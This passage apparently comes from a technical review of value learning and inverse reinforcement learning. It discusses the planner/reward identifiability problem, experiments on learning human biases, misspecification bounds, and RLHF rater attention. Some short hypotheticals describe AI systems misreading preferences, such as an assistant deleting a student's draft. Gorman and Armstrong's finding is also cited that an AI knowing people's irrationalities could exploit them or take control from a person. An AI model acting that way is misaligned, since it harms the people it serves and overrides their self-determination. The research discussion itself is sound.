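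That much is proved, but c bits can be a large difference. If c is 10, the prior could still favour the shortest pair over a degenerate one by about 1,000 to 1. The NIPS reviewer of an earlier draft said that the constant might be large and asked for an upper bound. The final version argues that the operations are short in ordinary programming languages (picking the best action takes little more than a loop) but gives no figure for c.

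The propositions also do not establish how long the sensible pair is. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much longer than the degenerate ones (Conjecture 9). They could not prove this because they had no formal definition of "sensible", and they remark that such a definition would probably solve the whole problem. They give three arguments for the conjecture.

One is that the sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another is that people judge the rationality of the same behaviour differently. American and Indian subjects explained the same actions differently, and people disagree about the rational answer to standard puzzles about risk, sometimes changing their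 minds when they hear an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

### Could the sensible pair be the simplest after all?

These arguments don't rule out that the shortest way to write down π is to run the sensible planner on the sensible reward. Each degenerate pair contains a copy of π, so a program for the indifferent pair would then consist of the sensible pair plus a wrapper, and a search for the shortest program would find the sensible pair first. The sensible pair is enormously complex, but so is human behaviour, so the pair's complexity matters only if something shorter generates the same behaviour.

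The strongest defence of the conjecture is that the sensible pair must determine not only the behaviour but also whether each action was a mistake and how serious it was. For the degenerate pairs this is trivial, because no action is a mistake under the indifferent and greedy planners and every action is a mistake under the anti-greedy one. If no short procedure can compute the real mistakes and their seriousness from π, the sensible pair must be longer than the degenerate ones. Nobody has found such a procedure, which is some evidence that none exists. But nobody has found the shortest program for a person's behaviour either, and that program might contain one.

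A comparison with physics suggests that the argument would also rule out inferences most people accept. Physicists split their explanations of events into laws and initial conditions. This split also has degenerate versions, such as empty initial conditions plus a law that exactly these events occur. These versions are about as short as the shortest correct split, yet most people think simplicity is a good guide to the laws of nature.

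Value learning differs from physics in that a learner sees a person's planner operate on only one reward function, the person's own, whereas physicists see the same laws operate under many conditions. This is a better disanalogy than the usual one, which is that prediction doesn't require the right split between planner and reward. A degenerate theory of physics or of a person can still predict every event, but value learning needs the split because the machine is supposed to serve the reward while improving on the planner. The usual disanalogy is incomplete because physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, and they can't learn that from a law that merely lists the actual events.

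The conjecture therefore remains open, but the flipped pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. In the alarm example, even a strict search would not avoid the flipped pair, because the double negation adds no bits to the description. The sensible planner picks the higher reward at weekends and the flipped one picks the lower, and their reward tables have the same numbers with opposite signs. If the machine chooses the wrong description, it will let the person miss work all week and wake them on Saturday.

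The shortest program for human behaviour may also contain nothing that resembles a planner or a reward. People would then have to decide which parts of the program a machine should respect and which it should correct, and they could not rely on simplicity to decide.

### Running time and other constraints

A prior that penalises slow programs as well as long ones might exclude the greedy pair, because its planner computes R_π for each option before choosing an action, and each computation runs the whole policy to check what the person would do. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such penalties, one adding the running time to the program's length and the other adding the logarithm of the running time. Neither affects the indifferent pair, which takes no longer to run than π itself. The greedy pair is also not excluded if the planner has access to the reward function's source code, because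 it can then identify R_π and run the policy just once.

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a planner that is indifferent in some states and greedy in others could get around this requirement.

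### Looking inside the algorithm

All of this concerns behaviour, but a person's brain contains more information than their behaviour shows. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob, who has been betting very confidently, can beat her only if he holds the last two tens. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

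Knowing Alice's algorithm could settle the question. One possible algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if the variable named "probability of winning" really represents that probability. Renaming the variables would not change how Alice plays, and neurons have no names. The learner has to work out what the internal states mean, which is the symbol grounding problem. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would help in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people who interpret her this way are already making many assumptions about her.

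### Normative assumptions

People infer what others want all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and compare their result with David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be.

Every method in the previous sections relies on such assumptions. Under the Boltzmann formula, people are more likely to choose better options. This excludes the anti-greedy and flipped pairs, but it would also lead a learner to conclude that the person in the alarm example wants to sleep in on weekdays. Evans and colleagues excluded most planners by allowing only a few kinds of error. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that, with minimal assumptions, a learner could infer the rest from data. They thought it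 promising to start from noisy rationality and let a flexible planner adapt.

The number of assumptions needed is an empirical question. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples suffice, such as "this is a case of anchoring, and anchoring is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational". Once the learner has a rough idea of what a preference is, it can refine that idea using psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels. Without that rough idea, the extra text is just more behaviour, and a learner could treat every sentence, true or not, as something a perfectly rational author had a reason to write.

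In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases do not form separate groups. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste and has little in common with hindsight bias or racial bias. A learner would then sort the labelled examples correctly but make mistakes on cases only slightly different from them. Greater intelligence would not help, just as it does not help an image classifier when the labels don't determine how to classify ambiguous cases.

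In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong tries to supply the missing assumptions. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of IRL in which the machine does most of the inferring, while people supply the definitions, the assumptions and the method for combining the results. Its central assumption is that preferences exist in people's mental models. When someone imagines being rich and being poor and prefers being rich, that comparison counts as a "partial preference", weighted by how strongly they feel it. The machine would estimate how a person would answer short hypothetical questions, chosen so that asking them wouldn't change the person's mind. It would then group similar partial preferences, extend them to new situations and add them up by weight. Preferences about preferences,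 such as wanting to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights of the others.

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies this procedure to a simple invented agent whose preferences are contradictory and incomplete, and suggests that there may be a cleaner way to combine them. Applying the procedure to real people is harder because the machine would have to identify mental models in a brain, which raises the same problem of unnamed variables as the poker example. It would also have to extend preferences far beyond the situations people have in mind when they form them. For example, someone may value happy experiences without knowing how to tell whether an unfamiliar physical system is having one.

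Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give a different reason to aim at preferences directly. A system that knows people's irrationalities can exploit them without providing anything of value in return. They model a recommendation system with different levels of knowledge about its users, and conclude that an AI is more dangerous when it knows people's irrationalities than when it knows their values. Even a machine that knew the right reward function might pursue it by taking control away from an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not yet capture self-determination.

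## Can a machine learn people's biases from data?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule out a learner that makes a few assumptions about people and learns the rest from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to build one in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They replaced the hand-written human model with a neural network trained to plan as a person does, mistakes included.

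They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that inference could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

### A neural network as the planner

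Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, so that behaviour in thousands of tasks is evidence about one planner. That assumption alone is not enough to identify the planner, because the flipped pair still fits every task as well as the sensible pair does. They therefore also assume either that the learner already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

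Their network is a value iteration network, which imitates a standard planning method called value iteration. This method calculates how good each square of a grid is by adding the reward for a move to the value of the square it leads to, and repeats this until the values settle. A move only reaches neighbouring squares, so a convolution (the operation image-recognition networks use to combine neighbouring pixels) can perform each step. The network performs ten steps. Its weights determine how it combines the squares, so training can in principle make it give too little weight to distant rewards or use the wrong odds of a slip, as a biased person would.

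Given a map w and a reward function R, the network with weights θ gives each action a probability f. Training minimises

L(θ, R) = −Σ log f(a | s, w, R; θ)

where the sum runs over the person's actions. If the learner knows R, it adjusts θ until the network acts like the person. If it has already learned θ, it holds the network fixed and adjusts R instead. Both steps use backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each number would alter L.

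The first algorithm trains the network on the tasks with known rewards, then infers the rewards in the remaining tasks. The second has no known rewards. It trains the network to copy a simulated optimal agent, uses that network to make a first guess at the rewards, and then adjusts θ and R together to fit the person's behaviour. Only this starting point keeps the planner near optimal, because L has no penalty for moving away from optimal planning.

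### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on random 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties and the agent sometimes slipped sideways when it moved. They simulated six demonstrators instead of using people: an optimal one, Naive and Sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a myopic one that planned only a few steps ahead, and two that overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would go as intended. Each also had a noisy version that chose actions using the Boltzmann formula.

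For each demonstrator, the learner received 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid. The first algorithm knew the rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the other 1,000. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network on simulated optimal or Boltzmann agents, which amounts to assuming one of those human models. They scored each method by the reward an optimal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. They also checked how often each method predicted the demonstrator's actions in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. The table shows the average results.

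| Method | Reward, six noise-free demonstrators | Reward, six noisy demonstrators | Reward, all twelve | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% | 59% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% | 59% |
| Learn planner from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 60% |
| Learn jointly from a rational start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% | 61% |
| Learn jointly without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 69% |
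| Exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% | 24% |

Joint learning without the rational start predicted actions best for all twelve demonstrators but recovered almost none of the reward, scoring 2.6% for each. The identical scores suggest that the inferred reward didn't depend on the demonstrator and that the network had learned to produce the behaviour without using the reward. If so, ordinary training had led to something like Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner. The exact planner predicted actions little better than guessing among the five possible moves, but it recovered nearly all the reward from noise-free demonstrators. As Steinhardt and Evans had warned could happen, the model with the better predictions gave the worse account of what the demonstrators wanted, even on new grids.

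### How much did learning the biases help?

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning a planner is "dwarfed" by the loss from planning with an approximate network. They based this on the optimal demonstrator, from which an exact planner (a form of value iteration smooth enough for backpropagation) recovered 98.1% of the reward and the first algorithm 86.9%, a loss of 11 points. But learning the planner from known rewards gained about 10 points on average over assuming Boltzmann rationality, so the two effects are about the same size.

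The exact planner also did best on the other five noise-free demonstrators. But over all twelve it averaged well below both learning algorithms, because it recovered only 8.7% of the reward from the plain Boltzmann demonstrator and less than half from the noisy discounters. The network that assumed optimality failed on the same demonstrators, so the likely cause is the treatment of noise. Shah and colleagues did not test an exact planner that assumed Boltzmann noise. It might have beaten the learned planners on the noisy demonstrators too, in which case their conclusion would stand.

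Most of the gain from learning also has little to do with systematic bias. A designer who knew only whether each demonstrator was noisy, and assumed Boltzmann rationality if so and optimality if not, would average 85.7% of the reward. Joint learning from a rational start averaged 86.4%. Learning from known rewards did better, but nearly all of its lead over that designer comes from the noisy Naive and Sophisticated discounters, where it recovered 98.5% and 98.8% of the reward, against 77.3% and 74.5% for the Boltzmann assumption. In those two cases the network seems to have learned something about the bias. In the noise-free cases, bias may hardly affect the score because, as Shah and colleagues point out, a learner can do well by finding the best square, and a biased demonstrator who eventually gets there reveals which square that is.

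### How close does a human model have to be?

A human model will contain errors whether a researcher writes it or a network learns it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore examines whether a mostly accurate model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward. Skalse and Abate write that misspecification may be practically insurmountable if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward.

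In the earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate studied a learner with unlimited data. Let f be the learner's human model and g the true process that turns the person's reward function R into behaviour. The learner infers a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The model is robust to the error if every such R′ is equivalent to R, either in the weak sense that they have the same best policies or in the strong sense that they rank all policies in the same order.

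In the weak sense, the Boltzmann model tolerates any pattern of errors as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This condition is broad, but it excludes procrastination and any other bias that makes a worse action the most likely. In the strong sense, the model tolerates only a wrong value of β. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no errors in either sense.

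None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor. To see why, choose any number Φ(s) for each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run with discount factor γ, the additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run starts. The altered reward leads to the same behaviour as the original, so a learner that assumes γ can't tell them apart. If the true discount factor is γ′, however, the additions come to

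−Φ(s₀) + (γ − γ′) × (Φ(s₁) + γ′Φ(s₂) + γ′²Φ(s₃) + …)

Even if γ exceeds γ′ by only 0.01, setting Φ to 1,000 in one state makes each visit there worth an extra 10 before discounting, which can easily change the best policy.

A wrong model of what actions do causes similar problems. If a learner's model gives a move a 50% chance of success, the learner can't distinguish a reward of 0 for every outcome from a reward of 100 for success and −100 for failure, because the move is worth 0 on average under both. If the move actually succeeds 60% of the time, it is worth 20 on average under the second reward function.

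These theorems require the best policies to be exactly right, and they mostly allow any reward function. Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly the right policies. They also noted that a wrong discount factor does no harm if the learner knows that only one transition carries reward. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when both functions give the same ranking of policies. Using this measure, they found that very mild misspecification could cause very large errors.

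Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) were more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured a model's error by its KL divergence from the person's behaviour, which is zero when the two assign the same probabilities to actions and grows as those probabilities differ more. Their worst case applies when actions are continuous. For any data and any human model, there is a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose inferred reward has more than half the largest possible squared error. To construct this person, however, they had to alter the behaviour at precisely the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

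They also proved a reassuring result for models in which the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where c is the strength of the concavity. The guarantee can still be very loose. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by 2A·Rmax·|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)), where A is the number of actions and Rmax the largest reward. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, this comes to 400, so the guarantee means little unless c is very large.

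Their experiments were more encouraging than that bound. They trained a policy to imitate pooled Lunar Lander games from ten people. They then changed the learner's human model in steps from a near-optimal pilot to this policy, and the error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved. But the learner had to infer only one number, the horizontal position of the landing pad.

That probably explains much of the disagreement. When a learner has only one number to infer, the invented values of Φ that cause trouble in Skalse and Abate's theorems cannot arise. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify a single reward function, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. The accuracy a human model needs therefore depends on how much of the reward's form is specified in advance.

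Better data does not remove the problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets a learner choose the environments in which it watches an expert. In simulated mazes, 20 demonstrations chosen this way were as useful as 100 spread evenly over the available mazes. The paper's upper bound on the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, but only if the expert follows the assumed model with a known level of noise. Otherwise the bound includes an additional term proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

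### Mistakes that reveal preferences

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a correct model of a bias helps a learner. To avoid the approximation that hampered Shah and colleagues, they used exact Bayesian inference in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. They also simulated the people, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the learner's answer. Each of their eight kinds of irrationality, including myopia, optimism and loss aversion, changes one part of value iteration.

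A learner that treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid, a myopic person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The Boltzmann learner infers that the larger one can't be much better. A learner with a rough model of the bias often avoided this failure. In many cases, learners that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, or confused two kinds of myopia, did much better than the Boltzmann learner.

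A learner with the correct model could learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one. With enough data, this happened for seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at some strength. A rational person who prefers tea to coffee always picks tea, even if the preference is slight. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes picks coffee, but less often when the preference for tea is stronger, so the learner can infer the strength of the preference from how often they pick each drink. Chan and colleagues proved that in some environments a learner can identify the reward completely from Boltzmann-rational behaviour but can learn nothing about it from rational behaviour.

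The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged almost the same way under all four, so the learner gained almost no information (0.004 in natural-log units). A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much they valued speed. The learner then gained 0.696, about enough to narrow four possibilities to two.

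Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on having a precise model of the bias. The comparison also uses each bias at its most informative strength, which real people's biases may not have. The researchers suggest training people to act myopically when demonstrating a task to a robot, but they have not tested this.

### Asking about what people overlooked

Some recent work has the machine ask the person about possible mistakes. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and sometimes passes close to a laptop. To represent uneven attention, the researchers give each feature of the task its own β:

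P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the path, so the demonstrations can't show whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or forgot about it.

The system looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, tells the person which one is uncertain, and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. It then treats the new demonstrations as reflecting what the person wants, which is a fairly modest normative assumption. In a study with twelve people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation raised the reward score by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while demonstrations given without guidance lowered it by 0.018. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small. The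 researchers made sure that the explanation always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether the system can find what real people overlook.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies the idea to choices between two paths, which take less effort than demonstrations. In simulation, aiming the questions at overlooked features improved the reward score after five questions by an average of 13% over a standard method of choosing questions. In a second study of twelve people, both the targeted questions and a prompt about what to focus on led to better rewards. But someone prompted to think only about the laptop reveals nothing about how much it matters compared with keeping the cup upright. In simulations with one overlooked feature, results with prompts improved at first and then declined.

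The same ambiguity would arise in RLHF, when people compare a chatbot's answers. If a rater never checks the facts, the β for accuracy is close to zero, and the rater's choices look like those of someone who doesn't care whether an answer is true. A reward model fitted with the usual single, fixed β would therefore give accuracy almost no weight, even if the rater cares about it.
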